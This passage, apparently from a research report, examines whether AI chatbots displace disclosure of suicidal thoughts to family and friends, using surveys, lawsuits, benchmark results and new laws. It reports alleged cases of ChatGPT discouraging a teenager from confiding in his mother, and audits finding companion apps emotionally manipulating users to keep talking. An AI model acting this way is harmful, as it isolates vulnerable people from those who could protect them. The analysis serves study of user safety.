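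In the flattery experiments, people felt more strongly that they had talked a problem through enough, and someone who has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might also feel they have talked about them enough. But putting those thoughts into words for the first time with a chatbot may also make them easier to say again.

### Four possible outcomes

Whether a chatbot has displaced a disclosure depends on both what the person does now and what they would have done without it.

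| | Tells a person while using the AI | Tells only the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would have told a person without the AI | No change | Displacement |
| Would have told nobody without the AI | Gain | No change |

In the invented case of the two sisters, the chatbot displaces a disclosure if the woman would have mentioned her suicidal thoughts during an evening call but now mentions them only to the chatbot. If she had hidden them from her sister for a year and would have kept hiding them, the chatbot displaces no disclosure, although fewer calls still give her sister fewer chances to notice a change. If the chatbot persuades her to tell her sister, she gains some protection.

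Researchers can find out whom a chatbot user told about suicidal thoughts, but not whom the user would have told without the chatbot. Suppose that, of 100 users with suicidal thoughts, 45 have told a person and 55 have told only the chatbot. If 70 would have told a person without the chatbot, it displaced 25 disclosures. If only 20 would have, it led 25 more users to tell a person. A survey would find the same 45 and 55 in either case.

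Even a randomised trial would measure only a chatbot's net effect on how many people tell someone about their suicidal thoughts. If 50 in 100 people told someone in the group without a chatbot and 45 in 100 did in the group with one, the chatbot might have stopped 5 people from telling someone and prompted none, or stopped 30 and prompted 25. In the second case, those 30 people would be in more danger than the small average difference suggests.

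Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker at the University of Denver who specialises in suicide prevention, suspects that people disclose suicidal thoughts to chatbots more often than to other people (*Chatbots and Suicide*, Speaking of Suicide, 2025). If she is right, some of these disclosures do not displace telling a person. For example, if 45% of a group would tell a person and 70% tell a chatbot, at least 25% of the group are telling the chatbot something they would not have told a person.

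Confiding in a chatbot may also replace only part of what someone would tell another person, or delay it. A man may tell a friend that he has been feeling low but tell only a chatbot that he has a plan. Another may confide in a chatbot first and tell his wife in June what he would otherwise have told her in March. A survey might count both men as having told someone, even though the friend didn't know about the plan and the wife found out three months late.

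### What young chatbot users keep to themselves

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Among respondents, 19.2% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody about it.

The second figure, 63.3%, is the share of the young people who had told no one about their chatbot use. It does not measure displacement, because the researchers did not ask whether the young people had told anyone about their distress. The 63.3% would include both a girl who has told her mother about her panic attacks but not that she asked ChatGPT about them, and a boy who has told nobody about either.

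The distress was also often fairly ordinary. The question in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covered advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Most teenagers feel one of those in any given week, and few are suicidal. The sample included only about 190 chatbot users, so the 63.3% could easily be off by seven points in either direction.

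Some results suggest that young people use chatbots alongside other help. Those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for advice (interval 1.18 to 3.03). If 17% of those who had not spoken to a physician used one, about 28% of those who had would have used one. These young people had told at least one adult something, but they probably also had more to worry about, and they might have told the physician more if they hadn't had a chatbot.

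AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 28.0% had told friends about their chatbot use and 16.4% had told trusted adults such as parents, teachers or physicians. These are probably shares of all the chatbot users, so about five in six had not told a trusted adult. Even if the chatbot displaced no human contact, parents who don't know that their child confides in a chatbot can't ask about those conversations.

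Young people's use of chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, according to RAND. If the same team also asked each year whether young people had told anyone about their distress, and the share who had fell as chatbot use rose, that would be early evidence of displacement. Something else could also have made them more secretive.

### Why people in a crisis tell a chatbot first

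Ajmani and colleagues come closer to answering the question in their crisis study because they asked people why they had not gone to somebody else. Of the 53 respondents, 33% feared that others would judge them, 32% had no access to a professional or someone close to them at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. Each reason suggests something different about what respondents would have done without a chatbot.

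People who confide in a chatbot because they fear judgement would often probably have told nobody otherwise. One respondent was distressed about being LGBTQ+ in an area they described as homophobic and had not come out to family or friends, so the chatbot probably didn't replace anyone. It is less clear whether chatbots replaced human contact for respondents who cited lack of access. Some had a regular therapist who was unavailable when they were in crisis. Without a chatbot they might have told the therapist the next day, and a chatbot that calmed them overnight could make that conversation either easier or less likely.

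Fear of being a burden is the most troubling reason for telling a chatbot instead of a person, because in the interpersonal theory of suicide, believing that one is a burden contributes to suicide risk. A friend who listens gladly gives the person some evidence against that belief. Confiding in a chatbot is easier because it can't be burdened, but doing so doesn't change the person's belief that they burden other people.

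Most respondents had at some point tried turning to friends or family in a crisis, which is the kind of contact the chatbot might now be displacing. Only 7.5% had never tried friends, and 15.1% had never tried family. But in 40% of the accounts, trouble with another person had set off the crisis. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with.

After talking to the chatbot, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, and 16% went to sleep. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one respondent found the repeated suggestion frustrating. Another calmed down enough to ring their regular therapist in the morning and described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge".

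Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should work as a bridge to other people. It could help the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say, rather than only giving out a helpline number. They contrast this with over-reliance, in which the AI becomes a substitute that prevents human connection. One expert they interviewed suggested that the chatbot ask whether the user had a place or person to go to the next day.

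The results are consistent with this idea but don't establish it. Without the chatbot, the person who rang their therapist might have done so anyway, or might not have got through the night. Those who told nobody afterwards might never have told anyone, or might have kept quiet because the chatbot had satisfied them. The sample is also small, and nearly four in five respondents were satisfied with the chatbot's help, as expected from how the study recruited them. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts at the time, so most of the disclosures were about other kinds of distress.

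### Three deaths

Court filings and families' accounts give far more detail about who knew what. They cannot establish why someone died, since suicide has many causes, and the claims in a lawsuit are one side's allegations. They can still be compared on two points: whom the person told, and whether the chatbot encouraged them to tell anyone else. (Anyone in the United States who is struggling can call or text 988.)

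Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, and Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* quotes his conversations with ChatGPT. The family alleges that Adam told ChatGPT it was the only one who knew about his suicide attempts. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything.

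The family says that Adam described to ChatGPT a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and that ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about such pain for now. He also allegedly wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, then offered to help him think about who might be safest to talk to, or to keep the matter between the two of them.

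If the messages are genuine and the context doesn't change their meaning, this is the strongest indication of displacement in any of the three deaths. Records of someone saying he wanted to be found are rare. Even without the chatbot, he might not have left the sign. The family also alleges that he had earlier tried to let his mother see a physical trace of an attempt, and that she did not remark on it. A parent with no reason to suspect an attempt could easily miss such a trace. Someone in Adam's position is much safer if he can tell someone outright, but the chatbot allegedly advised him to say less.

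OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to his family's lawsuit, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also said that Adam had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people, including people he trusted, in the days and weeks before he died. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used the chatbot.

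These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The family's lawyers themselves say that ChatGPT answered Adam's most explicit messages by gently suggesting he reach out for help, then continued the conversation. He may have told people he was unhappy but told only ChatGPT about the attempts. The two sides mainly disagree about how much the suggestions mattered, given everything else ChatGPT wrote. A hundred suggestions do not show that a chatbot connected someone with help, especially if it also advised against confiding in the person most likely to provide it.

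The full transcripts would help settle this. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide what to make public.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiffs alleged that a 14-year-old formed an intense emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide, according to *AI Product Liability* (2026), an overview by the law firm K&L Gates. Someone so attached to a chatbot might well confide in it before anyone else, but they might also tell a parent or a friend, so the attachment alone does not establish that the teenager confided in the chatbot instead of a person.

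K&L Gates notes that defendants in such cases often argue that a chatbot's replies are expressive content and that the plaintiffs are trying to impose liability for speech. Even if this defence succeeded, it would not settle who knew about the teenager's state of mind. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled. A settlement is not a finding that the company was responsible for a death, and it usually means that no trial will test the evidence.

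The third death became public through an essay rather than a lawsuit. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29, and her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote about her in *The New York Times* that August. Freedenthal discusses the essay in Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025). No person knew that Sophie intended to end her life, but she had confided in ChatGPT, which she had prompted to act as a therapist called Harry.

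According to Sophie's mother, Reiley, the chatbot Harry advised Sophie to make a safety plan, get professional help and confide in people who loved her. Reiley wrote that Harry did not kill Sophie, but she believes it helped her daughter "build a black box" that kept those around her from seeing how severe her distress was.

Freedenthal thinks it is unfair to blame ChatGPT for Sophie's secrecy. She hid her own suicidal thoughts from her parents when she was 25, long before chatbots, and people have always confided in diaries and unsent letters. She cites an Australian study in which 39% of young people with suicidal thoughts had not told their therapist. On this view, Sophie would have told nobody how bad things were even without the chatbot.

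Freedenthal acknowledges that a chatbot, unlike a diary, answers. A person who wants a response can therefore get one from a chatbot without going on to find another person, as a diary writer would have to. Reiley's explanation remains possible even though the advice Sophie received was good. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing what she would have done without a chatbot to talk to at night, which no transcript can show.

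### Where the lawsuits stand

California has brought many of the cases against OpenAI together in San Francisco Superior Court because they raise common questions about whether GPT-4o was a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In August 2026, the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The defendants now include Microsoft.

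*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints at about the same time. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances. This claim serves OpenAI's interests, but it is also true of most lawsuits at this stage.

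More case reports will add detail but won't show how common displacement is. By December 2025, Freedenthal had counted 11 suicides over nearly three years that public reports linked to chatbots. Almost 50,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. If 10% of them had used a chatbot for emotional support, the share Pew found among American adults in 2026, about 5,000 users a year would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The 11 cases are the ones in which somebody found the conversations and made them public. Nobody has examined what the others told a chatbot, or whether they told anyone else.

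### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Many people, however, credit chatbots with helping. Freedenthal describes a woman who told *The Boston Globe* that ChatGPT had several times stopped her from ending her life. A reader whose partner had died by suicide told Freedenthal that it mattered to be able to say "I'm suicidal" without someone calling the police.

That reader's fear is a common reason for silence, and the evidence from Allegheny County on compulsory admission suggests that it is sometimes reasonable. Another of Freedenthal's readers said that he used to tell his wife when he felt suicidal, until she left him. He then told his family, until they talked behind his back and called the police. He tried Google's Gemini only after that, and said it gave him nothing but a hotline number. In his account, it had stopped being safe to tell people before he turned to the chatbot, so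 the chatbot did not displace them. A survey showing that he confided only in an AI could not distinguish him from someone whom the AI had drawn away from his family.

These accounts have the same weaknesses as the lawsuits, except that they favor chatbots. Survivors can write about what helped them, while people whom a chatbot failed may have died. As with the students who credited Replika, nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. Freedenthal also warns that a viral story about ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack seems to have been a hoax written by ChatGPT. But she believes the several people who have told her that it helped them, and there is no good reason to dismiss them all.

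In an anonymous essay, a software engineer with a husband and children describes suicidal thoughts so intense that she set her phone alarm to go off every three minutes and aimed only to get through to the next one. She had confided in nobody else when she told ChatGPT that she had decided to end her life. It challenged each of her reasons, drawing on things she had told it in earlier conversations, and she is still alive.

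She had told only the chatbot, as Adam Raine allegedly said he had. Her story is good evidence that telling a chatbot can sometimes help, but it is no evidence that the chatbot led her to tell anyone else. Unless she has since told her husband, he still doesn't know to watch for the next crisis, and she would have to rely on ChatGPT responding as well again.

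## Whether an AI can supply the protection that is lost

The fourth premise is that an AI does not replace the protection people lose when it takes the place of human contact. The software engineer's case suggests that it sometimes replaces part of it. She told only ChatGPT that she had decided to end her life, and by her account its replies helped her stay alive. How much an AI replaces depends on whether the person has lost a sense of belonging or the chance that somebody notices a change, hears about suicidal thoughts, interrupts a crisis or gets help.

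### Belonging without another person

Baumeister and Leary argue that meeting the need to belong requires both frequent contact that is at least not unpleasant and a lasting bond of mutual care. A chatbot meets the first condition more easily than a friend can, because it answers at any hour and is rarely unpleasant.

Some users also feel the bond. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. But ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship, so the sense of a bond may depend on the app, the kind of person who chooses it, or both.

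The company that runs a chatbot can end such a bond overnight by changing the chatbot, whereas people rarely lose all their friends at once. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, users' posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. OpenAI's move to GPT-5 had a similar but weaker effect.

Mutual care is harder for a chatbot to provide. De Freitas makes the best case that feeling cared for is enough, although he writes about attachment, not suicide. He argues that AI companions comfort users by making them feel heard, and that users treat companions as a safe haven, much as they would a person. This view has some support in the interpersonal theory, in which feeling that one does not belong contributes to the wish to die. Someone who feels cared for does not have that feeling, whether or not anyone cares for them. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students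 who used a wellness companion became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university.

Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, argues that a machine can only act out care. The strongest reason to agree with her is that a chatbot's expressions of care, even in the same words a friend would use, are no evidence that anyone will come to help. When a friend says she cares, her words are evidence of what she will do later, such as driving over at midnight. A woman who feels well looked after by an AI companion may not realise how few people would do that for her.

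In the interpersonal theory, belonging also includes giving care. Companion apps can imitate this too, by expressing needs of their own. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. One companion wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such messages kept people talking longer. De Freitas suggests that users may give the AI some of the care they would otherwise give to people. If so, a companion that met someone's need to look after others would reduce the care their friends receive. This is still a prediction, and he proposes ways to test it.

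If the feeling lasted, it could weaken the wish to die, but there is little sign that it does last. The relief that De Freitas's team measured did not build up over a week, and the students who texted Sam ended no less lonely than those who kept a journal. Even a lasting feeling would not replace protection that requires someone else to act.

### The fear of being a burden

Someone who believes she is a burden can talk to a chatbot without feeling that she is imposing on anyone. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an experiment in which a virtual human on a screen interviewed people about their health. Participants who believed the interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed they were talking to a person. The paper also cites a British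 survey in which 24% of people who used chatbots for their mental health said they did so partly because they were uncomfortable discussing it with friends or family.

This relief may have a downside. Therapists who treat anxiety have long held that avoiding a feared situation preserves the fear, because the person never finds out what would have happened. A man who turns to a chatbot every time he has a bad night never learns whether his brother would mind a call at two in the morning. Van Orden and colleagues think that people who see themselves as a burden are nearly always wrong. If that is true, most brothers would be glad of the call, and each call he doesn't make is a missed chance to find out. But some relatives do respond with anger or phone the police, and in those cases using the chatbot spares him real harm.

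A chatbot might also challenge the belief directly, as ChatGPT challenged the engineer's reasons for dying. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that she was not sure a bot could help people overcome their barriers to reaching out. If it could, people who confided in one should phone their friends and relatives more often after a few weeks. If it only helped them avoid people, they would feel better that night but would not phone anyone.

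### How well chatbots recognise danger

The best models now respond well when someone brings them a problem. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on the same 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns each. Of these, 160 involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the patients and scored the replies, and its scores matched a consensus of clinicians on 94% of the items compared. Combined scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100.

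Almost every configuration scored close to 100 for clinical judgement. Scores were lower for exploring risk, which means asking questions that reveal how much danger someone is in. They averaged 80, and the worst configuration scored 22. Simulated patients may also be easier to assess than real ones. The researchers compared them only with real users who were not at risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk.

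A flatmate usually notices that something is wrong while doing something else, and Peart and colleagues ran a test closer to that. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking with what is in the cupboard, and drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single hint amounts to a crisis, but together they should cause concern. The support workers decided what a good reply would be for each scenario, from gently mentioning support to setting the task aside. The researchers tested six models in more than 7,400 conversations, giving the hints either in one message or spread over 21 turns.

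| Share of conversations that met the support workers' standard | Hints in one message | Hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score on K-Bench, but here it was one of four models that almost always missed hints spread through a conversation. A company could therefore truthfully report excellent results in conversations about suicide even if its chatbot missed gradual signs that a flatmate might notice. The two Claude models did much better, which shows that this failure is not inevitable.

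The test used scripted user messages, so the model could not get an answer to a good question, and the scenarios did not focus on suicide. Professionals set the standard, and an ordinary friend might miss the same hints. Professionals also miss a lot. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

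Chatbots also depend on what the user types, a weakness that these tests don't measure. A landlady worries when a lodger stops coming down to breakfast, but a chatbot can't easily tell whether someone who stops opening the app is in danger or has lost interest in it.

### When users disclose more

A chatbot that recognises danger still has to respond usefully. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a study with UL Research Institutes in which 43 therapists and trainees role-played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one at a time, including hopelessness, a past attempt and earlier suicidal thoughts. The therapists assessed 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in April 2025.

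The model invited the user to keep talking in only 14% of its replies. An invitation was about a sixth as likely at the seventh disclosure as at the first. If the seventh disclosure was about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to reach out to someone, but it named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, in only 41% of replies. It became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on. On the first turn, the chance that it did so was about 85% when the user disclosed past self-injury and 27% when the user disclosed past suicidal thoughts.

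The study covered one fairly small model, now well over a year old, and the therapists were role-playing. The result is still worrying, because someone who turned to a chatbot for fear of rejection could easily take its withdrawal as another rejection. In clinical settings, asking directly about suicide does not give people the idea and may make suicidal thoughts less likely.

More talk with a chatbot is not always better. Inviting someone to keep talking could help the chatbot find out how much danger they are in and whom they could call, but it could also keep them up late into the night talking to no one else.

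Users report mixed results. Among the chatbot users in the British survey, 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible mental health crisis. But 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Users can't be sure what would have happened otherwise, and the same person could have given all three answers.

### Alerts to people who know the user

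A chatbot can't be physically present, so its best hope of interrupting a crisis is to alert someone who can be. Most crisis referrals rely on the user to make the call. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature for adults that extends its existing parental alerts for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact is told in a short message that self-harm came up and is encouraged to check in, but doesn't receive a transcript.

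The company aims to finish each review in under an hour, which is quick for a human check but long for the engineer, who was setting her alarm to get through three minutes at a time.

The feature also can help only people who have set it up. In September 2026, NPR found that ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user, and that the voice version first suggested it might belong to another app. OpenAI said that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations and that adoption was good, but gave no numbers. To illustrate with invented figures, if one in ten people at risk has a contact, the system catches 60% of their crises, and half of the contacts see the message in time, an alert would help in 3% of crises.

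People who already have someone to confide in are the most likely to set up an alert. Ursula Whiteside, who leads a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that members of its peer support groups had wanted a way to choose a person in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Lockman expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant. An alert would make the most difference for them, because nobody else knows.

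### What the law requires in December 2026

The main American laws on companion chatbots require a referral to crisis services, but most have not yet taken effect. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the states that have passed such laws. The table adds California's second law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026.

| Law | Starts | What operators must do about suicidal users |
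|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 (in force) | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal messages and refer users to crisis services |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 (in force) | Refer users to a crisis service, under a protocol published online |
| Hawaii | 2026 (in force) | Detect suicidal messages and refer users to help |
| Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Rhode Island, Washington | 2027 | Detect suicidal messages and refer users to help |
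| Colorado, Georgia, Oregon | 2027 | The same, plus further steps for repeated or severe signs |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly 1 July 2027 | For children, refer to a crisis service and, if the threat is imminent, notify a linked parent or offer a direct line to crisis support |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets a user harmed by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It does not require the operator to tell anyone who knows the user. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the bill to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. Peart and colleagues point out that the New York and California laws require a response only to expressed suicidal thoughts, so a chatbot could miss every gradual hint and still comply.

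Adam's Law comes closest to restoring human protection, but it requires less than its publicity suggests. Senator Padilla's office describes it as requiring notice to a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires at least one of two actions, and giving the child easy access to a crisis line is enough. An operator must notify a parent, if practicable, only once it knows that the child has seriously self-harmed or died as a result of the conversations.

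Other parts of Adam's Law address displacement. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, or discouraging the child from taking safety concerns to a suitable adult. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT did the last of these. The law will also limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Most teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so these limits would not affect their use of it.

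Some proposals would involve a human. A bill that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) examined in April would suspend a chat after a second crisis message within 72 hours until a human moderator had reviewed it. A moderator might spot what the software missed, but the pause would cut the user off just after a disclosure, much like the withdrawal that Sentio's researchers criticised.

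China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The first draft required companies to pass suicidal conversations to human staff and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*). According to an article in Just Security, American laws concentrate too much on children and suicide and should treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age. If human contact fades over months, as the displacement argument supposes, rules triggered by a suicidal message apply late in that process.

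American law on chatbots is still changing quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, and McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted.

### False alarms, privacy and silence

Any system that alerts people will sometimes be wrong. In the invented example of OpenAI's detector near the start of this report, 53 of every 100 flagged users were truly at risk and 47 were not. If human reviewers pass on 90% of the real cases and 20% of the false ones, about 57 alerts go out, 9 of them false, and the reviewers drop 5 people who were in danger. Real reviewers may do worse, since the clinicians who rated K-Bench conversations agreed only 66% of the time on how severe the suicide risk was.

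The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. A sister who phones unnecessarily loses ten minutes. But one respondent in the crisis study by Ajmani and colleagues was hiding their sexuality from their family, and a message to a parent could prompt questions that someone in that position is not ready to answer. Adam's Law allows operators to withhold notice if it would put the child at risk of serious harm, but a company that knows a family only through a teenager's messages may find that risk hard to judge. Human review also means that strangers read some of the most private things a person has written.

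Alerts may also stop people from confiding. Freedenthal's reader valued being able to say "I'm suicidal" without someone calling the police, and Adam's Law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. Some teenagers will then write less or use an account their parents don't know about.

If alerts make some users stop confiding in a chatbot, the harm depends on what confiding did for them. A chatbot that sends no alerts can comfort a boy and urge him to tell his mother, but it can't tell her itself. If the prospect of an alert frightens him into silence, he loses the comfort and the urging, and his mother knows no less than before. If he keeps writing, she may find out in time. So alerts probably do more good where chatbots rarely lead users to tell anyone, and more harm where chatbots often do. Letting users choose the contact, as OpenAI does for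 adults, should mean fewer of them go silent, but the alerts would cover fewer people.

### A companion that misses nothing

Suppose someone built an AI companion that detected every sign of danger, never raised a false alarm, and always reached a relative who wanted to help. In the invented case of the two sisters, the woman's sister would get a message on the worst night of the year and phone her at once.

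A flatmate can interrupt a suicidal crisis that no one has detected just by coming home from work. An AI companion can only send for help, which may take an hour to reach someone who lives alone.

The sister would also know less than she used to. After months of short Sunday calls, she may not have heard about the trouble at work or the weeks of bad sleep, and she may be out of practice at calming her sister down. She would learn from the message that something was wrong tonight, but if the evening calls had continued, she would have known what it was, perhaps in time to prevent the crisis.

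A call that follows an alert also means something different. The sisters used to talk in the evenings out of habit, so one could protect the other without either of them thinking of it as help. Now one calls because a company has alerted her, and a woman who already thinks she is a burden might take that as proof.

The evening calls protected both sisters. The woman used to hear about her sister's bad days, which gave her some reason to believe that she was useful to somebody. A companion that contacts the sister only in emergencies would not give the woman that reason. And if the sister were in trouble, no alert would go out, because she has no companion.

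## How to measure the loss of incidental protection

Incidental protection leaves almost no records. When a flatmate notices that someone has stopped eating, nobody writes it down. If chatbots made such moments rarer, no existing statistic would show it. Researchers would have to decide which moments to count, then compare how often they happen with and without the AI.

### The quantity

For one person at risk, the loss over some period is

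loss = contacts without the AI − contacts with the AI,

where "contacts" means protective contacts with people. In the invented case of the two sisters, nightly calls would have made 30 calls a month and Sunday calls make about 4. If the chatbot is the reason, the loss is 26 calls. If the sister's night shifts would have ended the evening calls anyway, it is zero.

Nobody can observe the same person's contact both with and without an AI companion, so a study has to estimate the average loss across people at risk. In a randomised trial, that is the difference in average contacts between the two groups. Researchers should establish who is at risk before the trial starts. If the AI changes who has suicidal thoughts, the people who have them at the end of the trial would not be comparable across the two groups.

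A study should also report how many people in each group have very few contacts left, because a few people can lose many contacts without changing the average much.

Nobody can tell in advance which contacts will be protective, since any lunch could be the one where a colleague notices that something is wrong. The practical approach is to count all human contact and record who it was with and whether the person wanted it. Time with someone the person fears should be counted separately.

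Contact with other people has to be counted directly. Hours of chatbot use don't show whether the chatbot replaced television or friends, and loneliness scores can improve while someone sees fewer people. *Alone in a Crowd* asked people about several random episodes in their day and recorded loneliness and the presence of others separately.

### Five things to count

| Indicator | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
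|---|---|---|
| People seen or spoken to per day | Phone surveys, time diaries | A cashier counts as much as a sister |
| Days with no contact | Daily phone surveys | People may skip the survey on their worst days |
| Whether anyone would notice within a day | A map of the person's ties | Answers reflect mood as well as facts |
| Who heard first about suicidal thoughts | Interviews, donated chat logs | Coming first matters little if a person hears an hour later |
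| Time from first disclosure to a human knowing | Chat logs for the start, interviews for the end | A chatbot can lengthen it without delaying anyone's knowledge |

Neither of the first two indicators is enough on its own. A woman who sees seven people on Saturday and nobody for the rest of the week averages one person a day, the same as a woman who sees one person every day, but the first woman goes six days without seeing anyone who could notice a change in her.

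People at risk are willing to answer questions like these for a long time. For *Social connectedness as a predictor of suicidal outcomes in psychiatric outpatients*, Porras-Segovia, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) sent a short daily survey for 12 months to 550 patients of four Spanish hospitals who had recently had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Prompts several times a day show more precisely when someone is alone, but they sample only some moments, so an evening question about how many people someone spoke to is better for measuring the day's total.

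*I'd Rather Be Alone* (Brown and Scott, 2025) reports on 140 young adults at risk of suicide who were prompted seven times a day for 21 days. Their suicidal thoughts tended to become more severe in the two hours after they had wanted to be alone, whether or not they actually were. A simple count of contact would treat a young man who is sitting with his family but wishes they would leave as well protected. He may be, since his family could still step in, but wanting to be alone tends to come before worse thoughts. Each prompt should therefore ask both who is there and whether the person wants company.

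Time diaries have the advantage of predating chatbots. Since 2003, the American Time Use Survey has asked people what they did and whom they were with. The Pudding (2023) used it to follow people through one weekend day in 2021, including a man in his sixties with no job or partner who saw hardly anyone. But the survey covers only one day per person, so it can't show whether he saw as few people on other days, or whether he saw more the year before. It can reveal a national trend, but causes other than chatbots may explain it.

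A map of ties lists everyone a person is in touch with, how often, and which of them know each other. The interviewer can then ask who would notice first if the person went silent, and how soon. The nearest existing survey, done for the Red Cross, covered 4,000 British adults. Among those who felt lonely, 53% feared having nobody to support them if something bad happened, according to The Independent's *More than half of lonely adults fear no one will notice*. This figure measures fear, and someone who believes they are a burden may underestimate how quickly others would worry. With permission, researchers could ask the people on the map how long a silence would have to last before they got in touch.

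For the two sisters, both maps would include the sister, but the times would differ. If something changes at a random moment, the average wait for the next call is half a day if she calls nightly and three and a half days if she calls on Sundays.

Donated chat logs can show when someone first told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. In the deactivation experiment, 326 of the 442 people who answered Zhao and colleagues at the end of the follow-up agreed to share their ChatGPT usage records. Those records showed only how much they used it, and people may be much less willing to share what they wrote. In the Character.AI survey, only a fifth donated their chats. Logs also can't show whom the person told face to face, so researchers have to ask.

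The last indicator, the time from first disclosure to a human knowing, can make chatbots look harmful even when they delay nothing. Suppose two women begin to think about suicide in January and each tells her brother in May, but one also tells a chatbot in February. The indicator is three months for her and zero for the other woman. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting from a date the AI can't affect, such as the day someone joins the study, and comparing how many chatbot users and non-users have told a human by day 30 or day 90.

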